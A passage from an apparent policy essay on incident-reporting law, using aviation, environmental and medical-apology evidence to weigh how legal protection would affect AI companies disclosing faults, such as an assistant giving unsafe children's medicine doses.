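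Denmark made similar changes in both directions, first exposing aviation safety reports and then protecting them. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the reports' contents. The next year it received half as many as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. In 2001 Parliament made reporting compulsory, made the reports confidential and barred prosecutions based on them. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Because the law changed three things at once, the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the protection.

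The Danish reports may also have led to repairs. They showed that private pilots were straying onto runways, and the authority ran a safety campaign in late 2002. In Christensen's figures, such incidents fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. But there were only 23 in 2002, and the count depends on how many people report, so the drop is weak evidence that the system made flying safer.

Protection seems to encourage reporting and prosecution to discourage it. After a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport in 1998, Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. The court did not punish them, but controllers' reports still fell by half, according to the aviation journalist Moxon. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a newer programme in the United States under which controllers filed far more voluntary reports than before, and more candid ones.

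These results are only partly relevant to AI companies. The Danish and Dutch evidence concerns individuals who fear losing their jobs or going to court, while a company mainly fears lawsuits and bad publicity. Danish law also keeps reports secret, and the authority publishes only anonymous summaries. These summaries help an industry learn from its mistakes, but a parent needs to know which assistant gave the wrong dose and when.

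The evidence on companies is less encouraging. More than 90% of the violations disclosed under the EPA's policy concerned reporting and record-keeping, which suggests that firms used it mostly for minor violations. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after recent inspections or enforcement, though an earlier analysis of the same policy found no such effect. If Short and Toffel are right, leniency works best when companies already expect to be caught, as in the calculation above.

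Medical apology laws suggest that protecting only the words of a disclosure can backfire. Thirty-nine US states have passed these laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (Viscusi, McMichael and Van Horn, 2019) found that they increased malpractice risk on balance. Among doctors who don't perform surgery, they raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment, probably because an apology tells some patients about an error they hadn't known of, and they can then look for other evidence.

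The same would happen with AI. A family that learned of the unsafe doses from a notice could sue using the company's internal measurements, even if the notice itself was inadmissible. This would help the family, but no evidence rule would remove the cost to the company. If that cost raised the price of a protected notice from $1 million to $2 million in the example above, the company would stay silent under all three designs at a 15% chance of exposure. At 45%, it would still disclose under the two designs that protect the notice. Legal protection therefore looks like a useful addition to detection and penalties but a poor substitute for them. Nobody has tested this on AI companies.

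### The dosing example under such a duty

In the main dosing example, the provider would have to report the rise soon after measuring it but could add the filter without waiting for permission. It would message parents who had asked about children's medicine, and its public notice might read: "Between 3 May and 9 June, our assistant recommended an unsafe dose of children's medicine in about 6 of 1,000 test conversations. We had published a rate of 1 in 1,000. If you followed its advice in that period, check the dose with a pharmacist. We added a filter on 9 June, and the rate is now 1 in 1,000."

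If the provider sent this notice promptly, a family could use the measurement behind it to prove fault, but not the notice itself. If the provider waited until a reporter called, the family could use both.

In variant B, the provider would log the prompt line and the filter and report that the rate had fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would have no reason to message parents about a sudden fault, because the published rate had been accurate. Anyone comparing the two notices could tell which change was a repair and which was an improvement, which was impossible when both were described as "improvements to health answers".
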